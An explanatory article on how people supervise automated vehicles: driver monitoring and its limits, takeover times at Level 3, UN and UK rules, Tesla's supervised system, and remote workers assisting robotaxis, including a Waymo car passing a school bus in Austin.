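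They compare this to a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop without notice, and you must then finish the job immediately, with any failure entirely your fault.

They argue that a designer could be legally liable for failing to take a precaution if scientists already knew of a systematic link between its absence and a type of accident. They think the research on monitoring establishes such a link for Level 2 cars.

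The research shows that inattention is foreseeable. It doesn't establish that a driver with assistance is more dangerous than the same driver without it, because people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. Canellas and Haga mention six fatal crashes but give no mileage from which to work out a crash rate. Their conclusion is narrower than their title. They object to relying on human supervision "without express consideration" of what the person and the automation each need, which doesn't rule out a car that helps its driver keep watching.

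### How a car checks its driver

Carmakers' main answer is to monitor the driver. The oldest method is a torque sensor, which measures the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Newer cars use a camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. If the driver fails a check, the system can warn the driver, make the warnings more insistent, withhold assistance for a while, or stop the car.

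| Measure | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Detect force on the steering wheel | Where the driver is looking, and whether the force comes from a hand or a weight |
| Gaze camera | Detect eyes off the road, and in some cars a phone in the hand | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |
| Escalating warnings | Bring back a driver who has drifted off, and show whether anyone responds | Lapses too short to trigger a warning |
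| Lock-out | Take assistance away from a driver who keeps ignoring warnings | The first lapse, which may be the one that matters |
| Automatic stop | End the trip when the driver doesn't respond | Danger from traffic behind, if the car stops in a live lane |

Drivers have found ways round the sensors. Some Tesla owners in the interviews Suryana analysed put weight on the wheel. Koopman describes people blocking gaze tracking with sunglasses, and holding a phone above the steering wheel so that the camera registers them as watching the road. He also warns that some people seem to buy these systems to get home after drinking, and wants cars to detect impairment and prevent the system from engaging.

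A more basic limit, which applies to honest drivers too, is that a camera only measures where the eyes point. Someone can look straight at a red light without registering that the car isn't slowing for it. The warning can also come too late. In the worked case above, a car travelling at 70 reaches the lorry in 3.2 seconds, before a system that waits five seconds would warn a distracted driver.

Koopman therefore wants monitoring to become attention management, in which the car helps the driver to stay alert and withdraws assistance if that fails. After a crash blamed on inattention, he would ask whether the monitoring detected the inattention, and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk, such as driving more cautiously. Many systems on sale do badly by that test. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards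 of 14 partial automation systems, finding 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

Monitoring can't guard against every failure. Koopman separates limitations, which a driver can understand and plan for, from misbehaviour such as a sudden swerve that an ordinary driver can't correct in time. He regards misbehaviour as a design defect, regardless of how attentive the driver was.

### Keeping drivers engaged

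Monitoring catches inattention after it has begun. Cabrall and colleagues (2019), in *How to Keep Drivers Engaged while Supervising Driving Automation?*, surveyed research from several fields for ways to prevent it, and sorted the recommendations into six groups:

- avoid giving people the job of continuous supervision at all
- reduce how long or how much they have to supervise
- change how the task feels to them
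- use training, selection or rewards to encourage watching
- support the driver's understanding of what the automation is doing
- make use of information in the surroundings, such as the type of road and traffic

About 70 percent or more of the studies offered advice in one or both of the last two groups, while fewer than about 5 percent suggested avoiding the role. This may reflect who wrote the studies more than what works, since researchers who study how to support supervisors will mostly recommend supporting them.

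Uber reduced the amount of supervising by limiting its test drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift. Another option is to keep the driver physically involved. In Suryana's simulator experiment, drivers who turned the wheel together with the automation reacted faster when it failed than drivers who had to switch it off. But drivers who stay involved get less relief from driving, and that relief is a large part of what carmakers are selling.

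### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

A system with an imperfect supervisor could still be safer than a person driving without automation, if the automation prevented more crashes than the supervisor's inattention caused. But in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

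Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. The institute has found that cars with it run into the vehicle ahead about half as often. With emergency braking, the person drives while the machine does the tedious monitoring and intervenes in the rare emergency. With driver assistance, the machine drives and the person has to do the monitoring. Simulations of the Tempe crash indicate that the emergency braking Uber switched off would probably have done more than the person Uber relied on.

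Tesla makes a far stronger claim for its own system, that it is 10 times safer than human drivers. US senators have asked the company for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). A fair comparison would have to match the roads, weather, age of the cars and kinds of driver. It would also have to account for the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over, since those are successes for the car and driver together but failures of the automation.

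### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules used in Europe and elsewhere, sets minimum requirements for driver assistance in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force on 22 September 2024. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible at all times and must be able to override the system at any moment.

The regulation acknowledges the problem of complacency in almost the same words as Koopman: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it. It therefore requires the car to check that the driver is involved by monitoring whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give distinct warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it must come to a complete stop. Carmakers must also design the system to keep drivers from doing anything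 that isn't permitted in manual driving.

UNECE acknowledges that monitoring picks up physical signs of disengagement but "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Carmakers must provide educational material, but UNECE acknowledges that no approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand it. Carmakers should avoid marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

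The regulation's assumption that drivers will catch the system's errors is harder to defend. When the system starts a manoeuvre itself, it must be designed with the aim of following national traffic rules. UNECE concedes that full compliance may be impossible because the rules are so varied, and says that the driver's "continued involvement" should make up for this. But in the same document, UNECE expects the system to make drivers less watchful.

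Regulators have been moving towards more hands-off driving. In 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted draft amendments and sent them for a vote in June. They would tighten the rules on driver monitoring but allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the other changes might bring driver assistance too close to an automated driving system (ADS), according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A further proposal from April, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would let cars omit the prompt to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the alert driver in the worked case would need about 145 metres to stop.

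### Tesla's supervised system

The hardest test of these rules is the Tesla system long known as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now called Tesla Assisted Driving. It navigates, steers and changes lanes under a driver's supervision. AUTO BILD's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* reports that seven EU countries have approved it. Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety.

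The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has opposed Tesla's FSD system since the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's decision. It later argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that a function letting the car exceed the speed limit by a set margin was unlawful.

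That margin could reach 50 percent, which would allow 75 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone and more than double the braking distance. In November 2026 the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10 percent, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The change makes the driver's job easier, but the car can still exceed the limit and the driver is still held responsible.

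Outsiders can't easily check the Dutch approval. Tesla asked the authorities to keep the safety file sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla pressed the Dutch regulator, the RDW, to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026).

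The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the system in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency carried by Sina. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Drivers watching the lights could have prevented at least some of these six crashes.

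NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes since 2016.

A crash can have another cause even when driver assistance is engaged. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). In other cases the public can't tell whether the system was the cause. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a highway median and killed a man, but the company redacted information about the crash (Lambert, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*,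 2026). It also redacted the reasons why two Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes, with assistance engaged, before the fatal collisions described in Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026). Those two crashes would count against automatic stopping if monitoring had stopped the cars because their drivers were not responding, but against the automation if the software had braked without reason.

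In September 2026, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos can't show how common this is, because people rarely film drivers who are awake. But closed eyes are relatively easy for a camera to detect, so even a few dozen cases are a reason to find out why the cars kept driving.

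## A driver who takes over when the car asks

With a Level 3 system, the person in the driving seat may stop watching the road and read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. SAE International compares the request to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The driver therefore doesn't have to stay vigilant for long periods, which people using driver assistance struggle to do, but does have to stop another activity and start driving again within a limited time.

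### From the request to the handover

Suppose a car is driving itself through a motorway traffic jam at up to 60 kilometres an hour, the highest speed at which its system may operate, while the driver answers emails. When the jam starts to clear, the handover goes like this:

1. The system detects that it is approaching a limit of its operating conditions.
2. It issues a takeover request, using lights, sound or vibration, and keeps driving. It may also slow down.
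3. The driver puts the phone away, looks up, works out what the traffic is doing, and steers or brakes.
4. The system hands over control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car makes a safe stop.

Researchers call the time between the request and the limit the time budget, and the time that the driver needs to start driving the takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, express the relation between them as a sum:

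Time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer leaves time for what the driver still has to do after first steering or braking, such as changing lanes or slowing down. It also allows for errors in predicting how long the driver will take.

### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

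These are averages for groups, and individual drivers vary more. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took roughly 2 to 26 seconds to take over when it wasn't urgent. Most takeovers are quick, but a few take much longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that these slow takeovers determine the risk of a collision, and that the averages they report can't establish how much time is safe.

They also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments. The last column of the table shows each difference as the distance a car covers in that time at 130 kilometres an hour.

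| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +48 m |
| Looking at something else with hands free | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s | +43 m |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s | +18 m |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +49 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −36 m |
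| Sound instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s | −51 m |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a device slows a takeover far more than looking at one, because drivers have to put it down and move their hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest that a mounted screen would be safer.

Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent. Across the studies, they took an average of 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency and 2.25 seconds when a collision was close. Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Drivers who take over quickly can brake or steer violently.

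Takeovers are probably slower on real roads than in these studies. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car rarely issues a request gets little of that practice. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, and the safe stop exists for drivers like them.

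### Touching the controls is not the same as driving well

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues measure until the first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. They prefer this measure because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations and may be mostly reflex.

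Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver understands the traffic. In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflex reactions, but awareness was not the strongest influence on how well they took over.

Evidence from real roads comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers should already have been watching. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over, and examined 2,031 in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, it fell lower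 in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This happens partly because a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The result shows that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken control, though not that the drivers made things worse. A car that switches off its protection when the driver takes control therefore does so too early. Wang and Zhou recommend that the car keep assessing the risk while the driver's braking builds up.

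The buffer therefore needs to be much longer than the takeover itself. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, 2.65 seconds of this was takeover time and 6 seconds was buffer. Many experiments have used a budget of 7 seconds, but in one of the earliest, drivers with that much time still had a poor grasp of the situation.

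Drivers who see no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, so more time isn't always better. Liang and colleagues suggest adjusting the time budget to the driver and the traffic, so that someone holding a phone in heavy traffic gets an earlier request. This is sensible, but it only works when the car detects the limit well in advance.

### What a car can foresee ten seconds ahead

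During a ten-second request to take over, a car covers about 361 metres at 130 kilometres an hour and 167 metres at 60. If its sensors first detect a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead, the car has 12 seconds before reaching it at 60 kilometres an hour, enough for a ten-second request, but only 5.5 seconds at 130.

If the faster car waited for its driver, it would use up distance it needs for braking. If it braked immediately at 0.92 g, as in the earlier case, it would stop in 72 metres. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to take over and then braked just as hard would stop after 170 metres, 30 metres short of the lorry. A driver who took four seconds would hit the lorry at about 62 kilometres an hour.

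How much warning there is depends on the event:

| Event | Likely warning | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| The motorway exit or the end of the mapped road | Minutes | Issue the request early |
| A traffic jam clearing | Seconds to minutes | Issue the request, and keep its speed down until the driver responds |
| Rain or fog getting worse | Seconds to minutes | Slow down and issue the request |
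| Roadworks beyond the range of the sensors | Minutes if someone has reported them, otherwise seconds | Issue the request if there is time, otherwise brake |
| A stopped lorry coming into view | A few seconds at motorway speed | Brake without waiting |
| A car cutting in, or a load falling from a lorry | Often under two seconds | Brake or swerve without waiting |
| A burst tyre or a failed sensor | None | Keep the car stable and bring it to a stop |

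A takeover request at high speed suits only the first few events. The car must handle the rest itself, at least until it has dealt with the immediate danger. Zhang and colleagues similarly think engineers should concentrate on longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles instead of new kinds of warning. Slowing down also helps, because the car then takes longer to cover the same stretch of road.

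### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 applies this division of work to automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads, which must have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment later raised it to 130. The driver must be in the seat, belted in and available to take over.

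The regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. During that time, the car must handle hazards itself. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane from any speed at which the system operates. Within defined limits, it must also avoid a car that cuts in and a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. The system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent and could not be prevented by braking at 5 metres per second squared, roughly half of what a good car can manage on a dry road.

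Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and within the range that researchers recommend. But it is less than half the time the slowest driver took in Eriksson and Stanton's study, so some drivers will not be ready. Safety under the regulation therefore depends on how the car responds when a driver does nothing.

### The British criteria for a takeover request

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, is the fullest legal discussion of that response. The two commissions, which advise on law reform, set three criteria that a system must meet before the law treats it as self-driving.

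The car's request should be clear and should include vibration as well as light and sound. One in six people in the UK has some hearing loss, which doesn't stop them from driving, so it shouldn't stop them from using a car that drives itself. Vibration also reaches someone who isn't looking at the dashboard.

The Law Commissions declined to set a fixed notice period, because the right length depends on the road, the driver and what the driver was doing. They treated ten seconds as a minimum for motorway lane keeping. A company seeking approval would have to show that its request gives drivers enough time to regain awareness. Some people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without far more than ten seconds' notice.

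If nobody takes over, the car should at least come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Regulators could ask for more. A substantial minority of those consulted wanted every car to stop outside live traffic, but the commissions thought this would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver, because some British motorways have no hard shoulder. The commissions also wanted companies to disclose how often drivers were likely to miss a request to take over.

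The criteria leave open whether the driver must respond to anything other than a request. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to notice a burst tyre and pull over. German law requires the driver to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer drive properly. German legislators mentioned important road signs and bad weather as possible examples. French law expects the driver to obey traffic officers and make way for emergency vehicles.

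The commissions rejected all of these duties. Incidents involving burst tyres killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, when drivers were supposed to be paying attention, and someone looking up from a film is even more likely to panic and brake hard. A driver who may look away also can't be expected to notice a road sign. The commissions are right, because each exception would make the driver do part of the job of watching the road, which the law no longer requires.

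However, the system is harder to build and to approve if the driver has no duty to notice an ambulance, because the car must then detect it and either make way or issue a takeover request in time.

### Where these cars are on sale

By the end of 2026, the two carmakers that had sold Level 3 cars in Germany had dropped the option from their newest models, even though German law allowed it. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the country permits Level 3 driving at up to 60 or 95 kilometres an hour, depending on the system.

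Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and launched it in Nevada and California in 2023. The system worked only on mapped motorways, in heavy traffic, in daylight and good weather. In Germany it cost between €5,000 and €9,000, and in the United States $2,500 a year. Neither the new S-Class, which Mercedes unveiled in January 2026, nor the revised EQS offers it, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

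BMW's version let drivers read emails on the motorway at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It needed expensive laser sensors and cost buyers €6,000, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW left it out of the revised 7 Series because too few people wanted it to make it profitable. Development continues, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced a Level 3 system in 2025 but shelved it before any customer could buy it.

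Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to US drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, so its withdrawal left American buyers of new cars without one. Japan has permitted Level 3 driving since 2020. Honda leased out 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system there from March 2021 and later stopped making the model. In December 2025, China's industry ministry gave its first Level 3 approvals to two models, from Changan and Arcfox, for designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

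### Should carmakers skip this role?

Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said in November 2026 that the company would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4. The safety argument for skipping Level 3 is that a car should let its driver look away only if it can always stop safely by itself, in which case it doesn't need a person on call. The consultancy TechInsights, in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), says that BMW's account of weak demand is incomplete, because "the underlying handover problem was managed rather than solved".

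Defenders of the role can reply that most of the danger goes away if the car can always stop safely by itself. A driver who is asleep or slow to respond then causes a delay rather than a crash. The car asks the driver to take over mainly so that the driver can keep the trip going, much as a remote worker does for a stopped robotaxi.

This reply works well in a traffic jam, where the surrounding cars are slow and stopping in the lane is fairly safe. It is weaker at 130 kilometres an hour, because a car that stops in a live lane endangers everyone behind it. A safe stop also doesn't help if the driver responds too quickly. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds, before understanding the traffic, switches off a system that was driving competently. To guard against this, the car would have to keep its emergency braking active after the handover, as Wang and Zhou's findings suggest, and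 perhaps hand over control gradually.

As a car gets better at stopping safely on its own, it comes closer to Level 4, and the carmaker saves less money by relying on a driver. Many buyers will also rarely use a system that is safest in traffic jams.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that the role is dangerous. The companies mainly cited cost, limited usefulness and low demand, and none of the reports attributes them to a record of failed takeovers. Liability may also have played a part. With Level 2, the driver remains responsible. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) points out that a carmaker whose system takes over the driving takes on more legal risk and has to pay for more testing.

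Burzer doesn't expect Level 4 cars to enter mass production until after 2030. Until then, Mercedes is promoting a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as motorways. Skipping Level 3 therefore doesn't yet spare drivers the handover problem, and it means they must again watch the road continuously, on more kinds of road and at higher speeds than the Level 3 system allowed.

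## Remote workers who advise or drive the vehicle

A robotaxi or driverless lorry has nobody in the driving seat, so a remote worker may have to help when its software can't work out what to do. That worker may advise the vehicle or drive it, though most companies insist that their workers only advise.

### Where the vehicle uses the worker's input

Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the worker's input enters the vehicle's software, which they divide into three stages. At the Sense stage, the software determines where the vehicle is, what is around it and where those things are heading. At the Plan stage, it chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. At the Act stage, it turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The vehicle is driving and the worker is assisting if the software uses the worker's input only for sensing or planning, but the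 worker is driving if the input goes straight to the controls at the Act stage.

Whether a remote worker is assisting or driving depends on how the vehicle's software uses the worker's input, not on the equipment. Suppose a vehicle has stopped because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. If a worker steers over the shadow on the screen with a steering wheel and pedals, and the software uses this only to confirm that the ground is clear, the worker is assisting. A worker who moves the vehicle's wheels directly, by contrast, is driving, even if the worker does it with a mouse.

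Workers can also watch a vehicle or give it a single order:

| Activity | What the worker does | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the vehicle's cameras or data | The vehicle | Checking that it gets through roadworks |
| Remote intervention | Gives one order that overrides the vehicle's plan | The vehicle | Ordering a safe stop |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information, advice or permission | The vehicle | Confirming that an object is a plastic bag |
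| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates | The worker | Steering a stranded car to the kerb |

Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of assisting or driving, because people can only monitor well if they know what to look for. They take the term "remote intervention" from earlier work, and it overlaps with assistance because their definition of assistance includes switching off a defective vehicle. An order to stop is still worth separating from assistance, because if the vehicle can reach a safe stop by itself, the worker only needs to know that something is wrong.

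The test identifies who is driving, but not how much harm a worker's mistake could do. A worker who marks an area as clear may cause the vehicle to ignore an object it had detected there, or to leave its operating conditions. Shi and colleagues say the vehicle can't reliably avoid collisions outside those conditions, so the worker must keep watching until it returns to them. That worker is only an assistant by definition, but has taken on much of a driver's responsibility for preventing a crash.

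### What happens during a request

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote workers operate. All seven, including the driverless lorry company Aurora (2026), described this in some detail.

If congestion blocks a lane at a busy pick-up point, a Motional robotaxi stops and sends its remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. A worker there looks at the exterior camera views and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane. The vehicle checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays where it is if something is in the way. If the worker can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the scene.

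A Waymo car may send a request to a remote worker even when it could confidently proceed, and in that case it keeps driving while it waits. The system passes the request to an available worker certified for that type of question, and an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before anyone answers. If nobody answers a request from an Aurora lorry, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

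Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, list four kinds of assistance, which leave the vehicle with different amounts to decide.

| What the worker does | What the vehicle still decides | A mistake that it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels an object or a signal | Manoeuvre, path and speed | A label that removes its reason for stopping |
| Approves or adjusts a plan that the vehicle proposes | Timing, speed and the exact path | Approval of a clear path that breaks a traffic rule |
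| Sets waypoints for the vehicle to pass through | The path between the points, and speed | A waypoint in a closed but empty lane |
| Draws a path, with speeds attached | Whether to follow it, and how | A path over ground that the sensors misread |

Workers specify more of the driving further down the table, but their mistakes don't necessarily become more dangerous. The vehicle can check a path drawn by a worker against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. A label is harder to check, because the vehicle usually requests one when its sensor data is inconclusive.

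Drawing a path for the vehicle is also close to remote driving. The worker is assisting if the vehicle's planner can change or reject the path, but is driving, even without touching a wheel, if the path goes straight to the controller that steers and brakes.

### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin as a result of the simplest kind of request, a question about what the car was facing. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

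According to the NTSB, the Waymo car, coming the other way, stopped first. Three cars then overtook the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed the bus before the worker wrongly replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans.

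The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker made the mistake. Four cars had already driven past, which may have contributed by making the bus look inactive to someone who glanced at the scene.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the case to challenge all seven companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

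The assurance is plausible for collisions, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. But in Austin the lane ahead was clear. Driving on was dangerous because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was the subject of the car's query to the worker. The software most likely treated the worker's answer as final, and a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The NTSB doesn't describe how the software weighed the answer.

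A month earlier, Waymo had issued a recall because its software made a similar mistake on its own. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then started moving again while its signals were still on. Reports of cars passing school buses continued after the software update, and federal regulators opened another investigation in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

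### What would have caught the wrong answer

The question was badly designed because "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. Separate questions about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms would take a few seconds longer, but they would let the software compare each answer with its camera images.

A better safeguard would accept "Yes" from one worker but act on "No" only if a second worker agreed or the car's cameras showed that the bus's arms had folded away. A wrong "Yes" wastes a little time by keeping the car waiting for a bus that isn't loading, whereas a wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be crossing the road.

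Suppose a worker wrongly answers "No" once in every 100 such requests. If two workers erred independently, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. But they would see the same images, so a blurred or badly framed picture could mislead both, and the real improvement would be smaller. Checking against the car's own cameras avoids some of this problem, because the software can examine many frames from several angles.

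The car could also have kept checking for the bus's stop arms after it got permission to go. It was starting from rest, so it could have stopped again within a metre or two if its cameras had detected them. Or it could have waited for the bus to fold its stop arms or leave, without asking a remote worker. That would sometimes leave a robotaxi stuck in front of a broken-down bus, but the car could ask for help after several minutes.

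Waymo's letter describes a different remedy, which applies to errors in general. A worker who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before taking live requests again. Retraining may help if the worker was careless or didn't know the rule. But if the question or the picture caused the mistake, the next worker could easily repeat it.

### What a remote worker can do after a collision

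Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl. She had got out of another car in a queue of traffic and crossed the road quickly between two stopped vehicles. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 miles an hour, where the limit was 25, and stopped almost immediately after hitting her. She didn't need an ambulance.

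The remote worker who called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb was in Novi, Michigan, as the Austin worker had been. The car stayed at the kerb until the police came.

Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but even a worker who was already watching would have had very little time between the girl's appearance and the collision. The worker's job in such a case is to get help and clear the road. Waymo gives this job to a separate team in the United States, which also deals with police, passengers and towing. The team needs to see the ground close to the car as well as the road ahead, because someone may be lying beside or under the car after a collision and could be hurt if it moves.

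### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The table combines the findings Markey published on 31 March 2026 with the companies' letters. The delays are one-way times for a signal to travel between the vehicle and the worker. They do not include the time the worker spends thinking.

| Company | Where the workers are | Driving licence | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
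| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, but has an unused 2 mph tool |
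| Zoox | United States | US | At worst 333 ms | No |

Only Waymo uses workers overseas. Its chief safety officer disclosed this at a Senate hearing in February, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo has about 70 workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its remote workers are in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence.

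Markey's staff object that a foreign licence doesn't show that someone knows American traffic rules. Waymo answers that it trains these workers on local rules, certifies them for each type of request and retrains them every six months. An employer could well learn more from a test on the exact questions a worker will face than from a general driving licence. But a licensing authority is independent of the company, and the public can't see how workers do on Waymo's tests. Waymo did hire the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit the programme in 2025, and reports that the audit confirmed the programme follows an industry code of practice.

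The Austin case is weak evidence for keeping the work in the United States. The worker was in Michigan, so a rule about location would not have changed who did the work. Markey's staff ask whether the worker held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A foreign licence is an unlikely explanation for a worker based in Michigan.

The staff also apply the standards of remote driving to assistance too readily, writing that every millisecond may count when a vehicle in danger needs guidance. A worker takes seconds to read and answer a question, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay makes little difference, and no vehicle should depend on this kind of help to avoid an imminent crash. The staff acknowledge that nobody has established what delay makes assistance dangerous. Reducing network delay is less important than having the vehicle check whether the scene has changed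 since it sent the question.

Working conditions get less attention in the Senate report, though they affect whether workers stay alert. Aurora's workers do 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla limits its workers to five days in a row and uses software to detect inattention.

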